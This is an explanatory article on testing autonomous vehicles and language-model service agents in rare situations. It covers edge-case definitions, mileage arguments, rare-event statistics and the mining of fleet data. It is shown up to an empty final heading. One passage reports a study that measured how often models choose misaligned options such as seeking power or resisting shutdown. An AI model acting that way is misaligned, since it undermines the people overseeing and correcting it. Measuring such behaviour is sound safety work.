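# Testing autonomous agents on rare but plausible situations, and the limits of simulation

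## What edge-case testing is

Edge-case testing examines how an autonomous agent behaves in unusual but plausible situations that its developers did not specifically prepare it for. The agent may be a self-driving car, a robot, or a language model that uses tools to search a database or change a booking. An agent may do its ordinary work well for months and then fail in one of these situations.

Suppose an ostrich has escaped from a farm and is standing in the road at dusk in front of a driverless car. The developers trained the car's software on pedestrians, cyclists, dogs and deer, but not ostriches. The bird is taller than most adults, walks on two legs and can run as fast as suburban traffic. The software might classify it as a pedestrian, as an unknown obstacle or as nothing at all, and the car would brake differently in each case. Most human drivers have never seen an ostrich on a road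 either, but they would slow down.

The other example is a customer who tells a service agent, "Thursday morning works for me, but I cannot do Thursday morning." The sentence comes from *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a set of test conversations for agents that match people in Indiana with social services. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, picked exactly the right services in 39 of 48 conversations with cooperative callers (81.25%) and in 9 of 48 with callers who contradicted themselves (18.75%). One clarifying question would have resolved the contradiction, because the simulated callers had instructions to give the true answer when asked.

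### Edge cases, corner cases and the long tail

An edge case is a rare but plausible situation that may change a system's behaviour and that nobody specifically designed or trained the system to handle. A corner case is a rare combination of individually ordinary conditions. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, makes a similar distinction. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives the example of a corner case in which an iced-over road, low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway occur together. Designers expect each of these conditions, but the combination is rare. It is also an edge case only if the combination has some new effect on the system's behaviour, and not if the car copes without special design work.

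The ostrich is an edge case but not a corner case, because it makes the scene strange on its own. The contradictory customer has the structure of a corner case, because each half of the sentence is ordinary and only the combination is unusual. GPT-5.4's results suggest that the customer is also an edge case, if real callers rarely contradict themselves. The benchmark doesn't show how often they do, because Li and colleagues gave each of five caller behaviours an equal share of the conversations to make the comparison even.

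Under Koopman's definition, a situation also stops being an edge case once engineers have found it and dealt with it. A list of edge cases therefore applies only to a particular system at a particular date.

Others define the term differently. *Edge case* (2022), an entry in the automated driving vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, defines it as a rare but plausible value of a single parameter within a scenario. BSI's *Corner case* (2020) defines a corner case as a rare but plausible combination of two or more such values. Neither definition depends on the system, so an ostrich would remain an edge case for a car trained on thousands of ostriches. Connected Automated Driving's *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021) quotes a German-American specification that also requires the extreme value or "very presence" of something to challenge the system's capabilities. The survey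 *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) covers edge and corner cases together because so much of the literature uses the terms interchangeably. Koopman's definition is more useful to a tester because the point of a test is to find what changes behaviour, but it leaves nobody certain that a situation is an edge case before trying it.

The long tail is the very large number of situations that are each rare but together are not. Koopman (2018) illustrates this in slides for a NASA workshop, using a car that meets one dangerous surprise per million miles. If the surprises are of 100 equally common kinds, each kind turns up once in 100 million miles, and a billion test miles show every kind about ten times. If there are 100,000 equally common kinds, each turns up once in 100 billion miles, and a billion test miles reveal only about 1% of them. The car meets about a thousand surprises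 in both cases, but fixing every kind found would remove nearly all of the danger in the first case and only about 1% of it in the second. One reason to expect so many kinds is that conditions combine. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that the number of corner cases grows exponentially with the number of conditions that can vary. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent give more than a million combinations.

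An out-of-distribution situation is one unlike a model's training data. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman pictures training data as two clusters of points, one from dry days and one from wet days. A damp road after rain falls between the clusters, and a frozen road falls far outside both. A dry road slippery with spilled oil, however, is part of the traffic the data should represent, but it is so rare that even a large sample may contain no example. Developers who lack data on rain can collect it by driving in the rain, but they don't know where to drive to find spilled oil.

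The operational design domain is the set of conditions (places, weather, speeds) in which a system is meant to work, and it limits what a tester has to consider. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its wording from SAE, the engineering body whose standard defines the levels of driving automation. ASAM, an association that writes technical standards for the car industry, gives two examples: a slow shuttle on fixed urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system for four-lane divided roads in dry conditions only. The makers of the motorway system need not show that it can drive on ice, though it must still respond sensibly if ice appears. They also can't exclude ostriches from the domain, because a fence only makes them less likely.

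### Rare, new and dangerous

Much of the disagreement over the term "edge case" comes from treating three properties as one. A situation can be rare in the world, new to the system, or dangerous, and none of these implies the others.

Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that general-purpose vision software handles rare sights, such as a person walking down the street with a disco ball, fairly well. Olson has a commercial interest in saying so, but whether or not he is right, a strange object on the pavement usually doesn't require the car to drive differently.

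A situation can be common in the world but rare in a system's training data. Koopman's team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rainy days or construction zones, where such clothing is common. Some definitions of edge cases and corner cases depend only on rarity within a dataset. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) counts a scene as a corner case if the training data contain few scenes like it. *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (Hubert, Elghazaly and Frank, 2025) deliberately sets risk aside and calls a scenario an edge case if it is rare relative to a chosen reference set. It converts scene descriptions into vectors and measures the cosine of the angle between each new scene's vector and its nearest neighbour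 in the set. The closer the cosine is to 1, the less original the scene. The same scene might therefore score as unoriginal against a different reference set.

Passing a school bus that has stopped to let children off is dangerous, but the situation is neither rare nor still new to robotaxi companies. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes the safety chief of Waymo, the robotaxi company, as writing that its cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. The school district in Austin, Texas, had by then documented 23 illegal passes. In July 2026, the US road-safety regulator similarly told developers that emergency scenes are not "edge cases" (NHTSA, 2026). Researchers use a separate term, "critical scenario", which *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) defines as a scenario that matters for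 design or testing and carries a potential risk of harm, however often it occurs.

By contrast, Koopman's more recent essay defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, whether or not it is common, and a car that errs without an equipment fault has by definition met one. He reasonably wants to stop companies from excusing failures as rare. But if every such mistake is an edge case by definition, the claim that edge cases cause these mistakes can no longer be tested. It seems better to treat rarity, novelty and danger as separate properties, since a tester establishes rarity from traffic, novelty from the training data, and danger from what would happen if the agent got it wrong.

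### The parts of a test

Any test needs a scenario, which describes a sequence of events, their setting and the actors involved. It also needs a system under test, a simulator or test site in which to run the scenario, and a pass criterion, which is the rule for judging whether the system's behaviour was acceptable.

Researchers most often sort scenarios by level of detail into functional, logical and concrete ones, according to Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. "An ostrich crosses in front of the car" is a functional scenario. A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a bird 20 to 80 metres ahead moving at up to 15 metres per second. A concrete scenario, the only kind that can be run, fixes the values at, say, 50 metres and 4 metres per second.

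The system under test may be the whole car or one part of it, and testing only one part can leave out what makes the case difficult. If the simulator gives the planning software the label "animal, 50 metres ahead", the test skips recognition, the step where an ostrich is most likely to cause trouble.

A new UN regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to supply evidence from simulation, test tracks and trials on real roads (UN News, June 2026). Simulation and track testing overlap. In *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out that a rare event staged on a closed track is also a simulation, since the testers are simulating its occurrence.

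Pass criteria are harder to write than they look. "No contact with the bird" would pass a car that swerved into an oncoming van. In the tests of service agents, the choice of rule also affects the score. Li and colleagues applied two rules to the same conversations, one requiring the right services at the end and a stricter one requiring that the agent's database search contain exactly the caller's requirements. With self-contradictory callers, GPT-5.4 met the first rule in 18.75% of cases and the stricter one in 8.33%. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes τ-Bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, which passes an agent if the database ends in exactly the expected state and the agent's replies contain the required information.

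A rule of that kind needs a single correct ending, which can limit the customers a test includes. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which generates tasks for agent tests, makes solvability "non-negotiable". The simulated customer may resist for several exchanges but must eventually accept a correction. This keeps the scoring unambiguous, but it leaves out the customer who never resolves the contradiction, where the right response might be to do nothing except fetch a colleague.

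Tests also differ in whether the surroundings react to the vehicle. Suppose a car met the ostrich on a real road and recorded the encounter. The car's software crept forward, and the bird ran off as the car came near. The developers can test a new version of the software with a log replay, in which the other actors repeat their recorded behaviour. This is a good way to find out how early the new version detects the bird, but the results can be wrong once the new version drives differently. If it stops 30 metres short, the recorded ostrich still runs off on schedule and the software passes, although a real bird might have stood in the road for ten minutes. A replay can just as easily produce a false failure. A van that followed the creeping car at a safe distance in the recording can't brake in response to the new version, so it drives into the back of the stopped car.

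In a closed-loop test, the surroundings respond to what the agent does. The van brakes and the ostrich reacts to the car, so someone has to decide how an ostrich would react. Zhou and colleagues cite SimNet, a 2021 system that learned from real recordings how ordinary road users react, but for ostriches the tester is probably guessing. Testing the service agent involves a similar trade-off. In a replayed transcript, the customer's third message may answer a question that the new agent never asked. Testers therefore use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play the customer, but the test then depends on how well it plays the part.

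### Why rarity depends on exposure

Whether an event counts as rare depends on how many miles are driven, because the expected number of encounters is the rate per mile multiplied by the miles. If an event occurs once in a million miles, a driver who covers 250 miles a week should expect to meet it once in 4,000 weeks, or about 77 years. If encounters are independent, the chance of meeting it at least once in fifty years of driving (650,000 miles) is 1 − e<sup>−0.65</sup>, a little under one half. A fleet of 2,000 robotaxis that each cover 500 miles a week drives a million miles a week, so it meets the event once a week on average. If the software mishandles one encounter in ten, the operator faces about five failures a year from this kind of event alone, and there are many other kinds of rare event.

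Koopman, Kane and Black define an edge case as a rare situation that still happens often enough across a fully deployed fleet to be a problem. If a pilot project with twenty cars meets such a situation about once in two years, it may not have seen one yet. Expanding into new cities adds mileage and also changes how often particular situations occur. For example, a car is more likely to meet an ostrich in a district with ostrich farms.

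The weekly average also doesn't show that encounters can cluster. Koopman, Kane and Black object to treating them as independent, because many cars meet strange-looking pedestrians on the same evening at Halloween, and a blizzard affects a whole region at once. The cars in a fleet share software, so they also share its defects. An operator who planned for one odd encounter a week, with time to fix the fault before the next, may get fifty in one night.

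### What the evidence has to answer

With a simulator, testers don't have to wait for a rare event to happen, but Koopman, Kane and Black argue that even a perfect simulator would not settle which rare events matter. Developers can stage a rare event, such as an encounter with an ostrich, only if someone has thought of it or found it in a record or by search.

The tester then has to recreate the situation faithfully. A simulated ostrich or elephant has to look right to the car's sensors and move as the real animal would, and a simulated customer has to act confused in the way that real people do.

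When developers rerun the same tests and fix faults until the system passes, the pass shows only that they have removed the faults those tests can reveal. Software testers call this the pesticide paradox, after pests that survive a familiar pesticide. For example, a car that has been fixed to stop for a simulated ostrich may still fail to stop when the bird is lying down.

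## Why rare failures are hard to measure by counting

The simplest way to learn how a car copes with rare situations is to drive it on real roads for a long time and count what goes wrong. Testers don't have to think of each situation beforehand, such as an ostrich in the road, and the car meets rare events as often as they really occur. But the number of miles required makes this difficult.

### How many miles are enough

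*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, uses the death rate on US roads as its benchmark. In 2013 that rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car has exactly the same rate, the chance of a death in any one mile is F = 0.0000000109, and the chance of driving the mile without one is R = 1 − F. If all miles are equally dangerous and independent of one another, the chance of driving n miles without a death is R<sup>n</sup>.

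A long run without a death is evidence against a high death rate, because a car with a high rate would probably have had a death by then. Kalra and Paddock express the strength of that evidence as a confidence level, C = 1 − R<sup>n</sup>. For 95% confidence, R<sup>n</sup> has to fall to 0.05, so that a car no better than the yardstick would have only a one-in-twenty chance of such a clean run. Solving for n gives

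n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles.

Because F is so small, the required mileage is almost exactly 3 divided by F, and the same approximation works for any rare failure. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

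A test with no deaths shows only that the death rate is probably below some ceiling. To estimate the rate, the tester needs deaths to count. If the count is x, chance alone makes it vary by about √x, and a 95% interval extends 1.96√x on either side, which is 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count. For an estimate within 20%, x must be (1.96/0.2)<sup>2</sup>, or about 96 deaths. At the yardstick rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. A car twice as safe would need twice as many miles.

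Less severe outcomes are much easier to count. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, and by the same formula about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show a rate no worse than that. But a particular kind of edge case may be as rare as a death, and a good record on common injuries is weak evidence of how a vehicle would handle it.

Derek Jones, a software engineer, objected on a mailing list for safety engineers that a fleet of 100 cars is arbitrary. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. A regulator can see afterwards that most airliner types had few accidents, but at certification it has to decide whether a new type will also have few accidents.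 Jones's fleet would produce the evidence by exposing the public to cars whose safety is in doubt.

### Adding up the miles of a changing fleet

Large autonomous fleets now exist. Waymo reports that its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas up to June 2026, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the total is growing by about 50 million miles a quarter. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that Tesla claims just over 10 million autonomous miles for its robotaxis. It is unclear whether a human supervisor was present for some of those miles.

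Waymo's total is very close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it doesn't settle RAND's question. RAND's calculation requires that no deaths occur over those miles, while Waymo's headline comparison with human drivers combines deaths and serious injuries. The calculation also assumes that the car doesn't change, and Waymo's miles go back to September 2020, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026). To collect 275 million miles on its current software alone, Waymo would have to drive at its present pace for more than sixteen months without an update.

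That rule is probably too strict, since most updates change little and developers intend them as improvements. But an update can introduce a fault. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) tried to model the improvement directly, using 51 months of Waymo's reports on disengagements, when a human driver took over from the software. Based on 528 disengagements, their better models predicted a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next one. They warn against using such models to show that serious failures are very rare, because the latest update might have made the car much worse without changing the trend until the next failure.

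Miles in different cities aren't equivalent either. Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers, adjusted to the areas where its cars drive, are 0.39 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Phoenix supplies about a third of the fleet's miles and Atlanta about 3%. If the 8.6 million Atlanta miles were the only evidence and nobody had died in them, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below about 35 per 100 million miles, roughly 32 times RAND's yardstick. An assessor who counts the Phoenix miles towards Atlanta assumes that the two cities are similar in whatever makes the car fail. That assumption is weakest for edge cases, because many of them are local. Waymo plans to open in Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028, according to El Español, and none of the 271.3 million miles come from either city.

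### Counting what the assessor knew beforehand

RAND's calculation also treats mileage as the only evidence, although companies know something about a car before they put it on the road. Zhao, Strigini and their colleagues therefore start from an assessor's confidence before road testing and calculate how much the driving adds.

Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible death rate. Hardly anyone could justify one, and when failures are few, the answer depends heavily on details the assessor has invented. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor instead states a probability θ that the car already meets an engineering goal ε, which in the worked example is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The method then considers every prior distribution consistent with that statement and uses the one that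 gives the lowest final confidence.

Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst case always has just two possible death rates. For a run without deaths, the car's rate is either exactly the goal, ε, with probability θ, or just above the human rate, p, with probability 1 − θ. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds of the safer rate by about e<sup>n(p − ε)</sup>, so each mile raises them only slightly.

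The mileage required depends heavily on θ, the assessor's starting confidence. A final confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90% already has odds of 9 to 1, so the driving has to slightly more than double them, which takes 69 million miles. One who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles. RAND's 275 million miles correspond to starting at roughly even odds. An assessor who is already 95% confident needs no miles.

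So the method can reduce the mileage, but it needs another source of confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem, separate from the machine learning, that stops the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They concede that nobody has yet shown how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for driverless cars. Edge cases are a large part of that problem, because a subsystem that stops the car has to detect that something is wrong, and prior confidence that comes from simulation doesn't cover situations nobody simulated.

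After one death, a standard analysis with a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles to support a claim that the death rate is below 0.41 per 100 million miles. The conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence that the car met the goal. This is because the worst-case prior is now one in which a car that met the goal would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that this car did not meet it.

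*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how an assessor who suspects that test outcomes are correlated eventually loses confidence as failure-free miles accumulate. A car that kept meeting the same easy conditions would also produce a very long run without failures.

### The curse of rarity

Rare failures are also hard to learn from. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) analyses the training of a neural network on data in which only a small share ρ of the examples is informative.

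During training, the developers repeatedly estimate a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters to improve its performance. Let X be the gradient computed from one example. The usual estimator averages over all n examples in a batch:

μ<sub>1</sub> = (1/n) Σ X<sub>i</sub>.

Now suppose that the gradients from ordinary driving average out to zero, so that only the rare critical events B contribute to the true value. One can then set the ordinary examples to zero and keep the rest:

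μ<sub>2</sub> = (1/n) Σ X<sub>i</sub> · 1<sub>B</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>),

where 1<sub>B</sub> equals 1 for a critical event and 0 otherwise. Both estimators are right on average, but ordinary driving adds noise to μ<sub>1</sub>. Liu and Feng's theorem is that the variance of μ<sub>1</sub> is at least 1/ρ times that of μ<sub>2</sub>, provided that gradients are as large in ordinary driving as in critical events. If one example in a million is informative, the variance is at least a million times higher, and the usual estimator needs at least a million times as many examples for the same precision.

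Liu and Feng defend this proviso mainly for the start of training, when a randomly initialised network produces large gradients everywhere. Once the network drives well in ordinary traffic, those gradients should shrink, and most of the extra noise with them. The factor of 1/ρ is therefore better read as applying to an unfavourable stage of training than to all of it. But μ<sub>2</sub> doesn't solve the whole problem, because discarding ordinary examples creates no new critical ones. With ρ at one in a million, a batch of 100,000 examples will usually contain no critical event, so μ<sub>2</sub> will be zero.

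Developers must also decide what belongs in B. B needs near misses as well as crashes, because the network has to learn what successful avoidance looks like.

The older "curse of dimensionality" is a different problem. Each variable needed to describe a situation multiplies the number of possible combinations, as happens with corner cases. Go has an astronomical number of positions, but every game ends in a win or a loss, so informative games are easy to come by. Conversely, a system with a single variable can have a failure that occurs once in a billion trials. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives offshore platforms as an example of a system simple enough for engineers to calculate the risk of rare events directly.

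In driving, failures are rare and situations involve many variables, and each problem makes the other harder to solve. Importance sampling simulates rare events more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards, but its estimates can become very noisy when there are many variables. Deep learning handles many variables well but needs informative examples, which are scarce when failures are rare.

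### Fixing hazards one at a time

Developers fix failures as well as counting them. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that the long tail may prevent a fleet from ever becoming safe this way, however long developers keep driving it and fixing its failures.

If a car faces 1,000 different hazards and meets each one once per 100 million miles on average, it has one dangerous event per 100,000 miles. In 10 million miles of testing, it has about 100 such events. The chance of meeting any particular hazard at least once is 1 − e<sup>−0.1</sup>, or 9.5%, so the events reveal about 95 different hazards, with a few repeats. If engineers fix all 95, about 905 remain, and the car has a dangerous event every 110,000 miles instead of every 100,000. The next 10 million miles reveal only about 86 more hazards.

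The example assumes that all hazards are equally common. Suppose instead that ten hazards, each met once per 2 million miles, account for half the risk, and 500 hazards at the original rate account for the other half. Ten million miles of testing will almost certainly reveal all ten common hazards, and fixing everything found removes about 54% of the risk. Fixing what the next 10 million miles reveal removes less than 5% of the original risk. Testers find the common hazards first, so early progress is weak evidence about later progress.

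A larger fleet encounters more of the hazards, but the share it encounters also depends on how many there are. In 271 million miles, Waymo's fleet would encounter about 93% of the 1,000 hazards in the original example, but under 3% if the same total risk were spread over 100,000. Engineers can use a fleet's log to check roughly which case is closer to the truth. If 90 of the last 100 surprises were of kinds that occurred only once in the log, a standard statistical estimate is that about 90% of the risk still comes from kinds nobody has seen. The estimate depends on how engineers sort the surprises, such as whether they count an ostrich and an emu as one kind or two.

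The most doubtful assumption is that fixing one hazard never helps with another. A car that has learned to stop for an ostrich will probably do better with an emu. Suppose the 1,000 hazards fall into 100 families of ten, and fixing one member of a family fixes all ten. The car then meets each family once per 10 million miles, and the same test removes about 63% of the risk instead of 9.5%. Waymo makes a similar claim for its world model, a learned simulator that generates scenes and how they unfold. Because its developers first trained it on a very large and varied set of videos, Waymo expects it to cover situations that the fleet has never observed, such as a tornado. Its demonstrations show that the model can generate such scenes, but they do not show how much the car's driving improves on hazards outside those scenes.

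Koopman has more recently argued that the assumption may even be too optimistic, because retraining on a hazard sometimes fails to fix it. He cites a school district's failed attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects the problem arises in systems that learn the whole task, from sensor input to steering, because engineers can't easily tell which data would correct an unwanted behavior, but he calls this speculation. If only half the fixes worked, the original test would remove about 5% of the risk.

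A single general response to unfamiliar situations could cover thousands of hazards without anyone having to identify each one. Robotaxi companies, for example, already let a car ask a remote human assistant for help. In Koopman's view, the weak point is that the car has to recognise that it needs help, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. How heavy the tail is in practice therefore depends on the car as well as on the world, so it can't be determined from the 1,000-hazard example. The example does show that a large risk can remain even as the failure rate falls.

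### Predicting a language model's worst answer

Road testing yields little information per mile because each mile shows only whether a failure occurred. Testers can measure language models more finely by running the same query many times or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its words. They can then learn, for example, that a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000 even if it never appears in the test.

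In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, predict the worst behaviour in a deployment much larger than the test. They start with each test query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score often falls in a straight line as the score rises. The method fits that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to scores beyond those in the test.

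Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst query in 100 has a one-in-100-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, the exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If the line is straight, it halves again with every tenfold increase in queries, which gives a one-in-100 chance for the worst of 10,000 queries and one in 10 for the worst of 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have missed the behaviour.

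To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, mostly measuring the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, all from 2024. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. Underestimates matter more than overall accuracy in a safety test because they give false reassurance. The method's forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

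However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In a test of misaligned choices, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, the researchers varied the model's standing instructions. Predictions there were closer, with an average error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But that test used multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it has tools.

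Queries that are each unlikely to cause harm can also add up to a large risk. If 500,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is over 99%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

A line through ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the sample, and a small sample may not reach the part of the distribution where the points fall on a straight line. The experiments also extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment means extending it by six orders of magnitude, which Jones and colleagues expect to work but did not test.

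For edge cases, the most restrictive condition is that test and deployment queries must come from the same distribution. Given a test with a thousand cooperative customers, the method can predict how bad the worst interaction will be among a million such customers. But if nobody thought to test customers who contradict themselves, the forecast does not cover them.

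## Finding unusual scenarios in records of deployed systems

A fleet's records contain real situations that no tester would have thought of, but they are hard to find because nearly all recorded driving is ordinary. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said at the CES trade show in 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful, according to Tech Brew. It is unclear how she defined "helpful". The share presumably falls as the software improves, since developers learn little from recordings of situations the car already handles well.

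### Triggers and prediction errors

One way to find unusual scenarios is to flag moments when the car or its driver reacted to something. Motional's *Technically Speaking* (2022) lists brake taps, swerves and takeovers by the safety driver. These triggers are easy to use because the car already records its braking and steering, but they would miss an ostrich at the roadside if neither the car nor the driver reacted to it.

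A driverless robotaxi has no safety driver, so the nearest equivalent to a takeover is a request to a remote assistant for help. (For a service agent, it is handing the conversation to a human.) These requests show the company where its software was unsure, but outsiders can't count them. US Senator Markey (2026) questioned seven companies about remote assistance and told the road-safety regulator that they had refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

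Another method compares the software's predictions with what happened next, and it works even if nobody reacted. Motional keeps the car's detections and predictions along with the raw sensor data. A more powerful program later labels the same recording in the cloud, where computing time hardly matters. Suppose the car predicted that a cyclist would stay in the bike lane, but the labels show that three seconds later the cyclist was four metres to the left of the predicted position. Engineers can find every scene with a large prediction error like this one. They can also compare the labels with the car's detections to find objects that the car missed.

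This method can find the ostrich that the car drove past without braking, but only if the second program recognises it. If both programs label the bird a pedestrian, they agree, and the search misses it.

### Searching for a particular kind of event

When engineers know what they want to find, they can search recordings for it with a database query. Motional's 2022 system computed hundreds of attributes for each moment of a recording, such as every road user's speed and lane, and an engineer wrote a query using those attributes to find cars that cut in front of the robotaxi. This method works for cut-ins because they can be defined by positions and speeds, but it works less well for the dancers in feathered costumes whom Motional mentions meeting in Las Vegas, unless someone has already defined a relevant attribute.

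Ho (2025) explains in *Technical Speaking* that Motional's newer tool, Omnitag, works from examples instead of rules. Large pretrained models convert video, audio, laser scans and other data into embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for similar scenes), which Motional stores. An engineer who wants scenes with large animals picks a few examples, and the tool retrieves similar and dissimilar scenes to help build a small set of positive and negative examples. The engineer uses that set to train a small classifier, which then tags the stored embeddings without processing the raw recordings again.

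An engineer can therefore search for a category, such as large animals, that nobody had defined when the car made the recording, but someone still has to think of it. Ho does not report how many relevant scenes the tool misses. Companies tend to advertise search speed instead. In 2022 Intel said that its subsidiary Mobileye could search 200 petabytes of driving data and get thousands of results within seconds, even for extremely rare conditions.

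A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, can also grade clips without a specific target. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to select 20,000 clips from Motional's fleet. The model graded each candidate clip for difficulty from 1 to 10, and human experts confirmed 81.72% of those graded 5 or higher as valid long-tail scenarios. That figure doesn't measure how many unusual clips the model graded below 5. The model also received only front-camera images, so it could easily miss an ambulance approaching from behind.

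### From strange objects to driving decisions

An earlier collection, *CODA* (2022), tested only whether software could detect unusual objects. It contains 1,500 real driving scenes with about four such objects each, from more than 30 categories. Standard detectors, trained on large driving datasets, achieved a mean average recall of at most 12.8%. Recall is the share of objects present that a detector finds. Most detectors of the time could recognise only a fixed list of road users, but even one designed for unfamiliar objects did not reliably find those in CODA.

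Those results are now out of date, and detecting an ostrich doesn't determine how the car should respond to it. Newer collections such as nuReasoning test the driving decision as well. Waymo's end-to-end dataset, WOD-E2E, is probably the one researchers have used most to compare models on unusual scenes. An end-to-end system plans a path directly from sensor data, in this case camera images. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *WOD-E2E* that the dataset has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each. They give the total as about 12 hours, but the clips add up to about 22 hours.

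### A deer, from recording to test

A sample clip on Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* page shows a deer at night. Xu and colleagues describe how to turn a recording like this into a test.

Waymo uses hand-written rules and AI models to sort recordings into 11 categories, based on the labels its software has already given to objects in the logs. The "foreign object debris" category covers furniture, flooded roads and animals such as deer. Other categories cover construction zones, cyclists and cars that cut in. For a category called Spotlight, staff use Gemini to search for particular rare objects, then pick challenging scenes by hand. Human reviewers then check the search results and keep about 30%.

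A labeller next marks the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the deer is clearly visible and the car has started to respond. The system under test gets the recording up to this moment, along with the car's own motion over the previous four seconds, and has to plan the next five seconds. If the car has already begun to brake, that motion may be a hint, which would make the test easier than spotting the deer unaided.

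A situation may have more than one safe response, such as braking for a deer or steering around it. The usual measure, average distance error, counts only the recorded path as correct, so it penalises a safe swerve if the recorded car braked. Xu and colleagues instead use a motion-prediction model to generate up to 64 possible paths. They sort these by manoeuvre and give a varied sample, usually fewer than 12, to human raters. The raters choose three, at least one of which must be good driving.

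Each path starts with 10 points. A rater deducts 2 points for a safety problem, a late reaction or a traffic violation, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters can deduct more when several faults occur together. A path that brakes in good time for the deer might get 10, one that crosses a solid line to go around it 8, and one that drives straight on 4.

The rater feedback score (RFS) then compares the system's plan with the three rated paths, three and five seconds ahead. Around each rated path is a tolerance zone. If the car starts at 11 metres per second (about 25 mph) or more, the zone extends 4 metres along the road and 1 metre sideways at three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at five seconds. At lower speeds the zone shrinks, to half that size at walking pace. A plan inside the zone gets the path's full score, s. Outside it, the score is

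s × 0.1<sup>d − 1</sup>,

where d is the error divided by the tolerance, in whichever direction that ratio is larger. A plan 5 metres too far ahead at three seconds has d = 5/4, so it keeps only 56% of the score. The system gets the best result from the three paths, averaged over the two times, and never less than 4. The final figure is the average over the 11 categories.

Because of the tolerance, a plan that hits an obstacle can score as well as one that avoids it. Suppose the best path scores 10 points and stops 5 metres short of the deer. A plan that is 3.5 metres further along at three seconds and 7 metres further at five seconds also scores 10, although it ends 2 metres beyond the deer. According to Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* page, the tolerance zone is long because distances are uncertain in camera images.

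The finished test is open-loop, so the system proposes a path but never drives it. Xu and colleagues chose this because realistic simulation of the sensors takes too many resources. To see what happens after the car swerves, a tester would have to rebuild the event in a simulator.

### How well current models do

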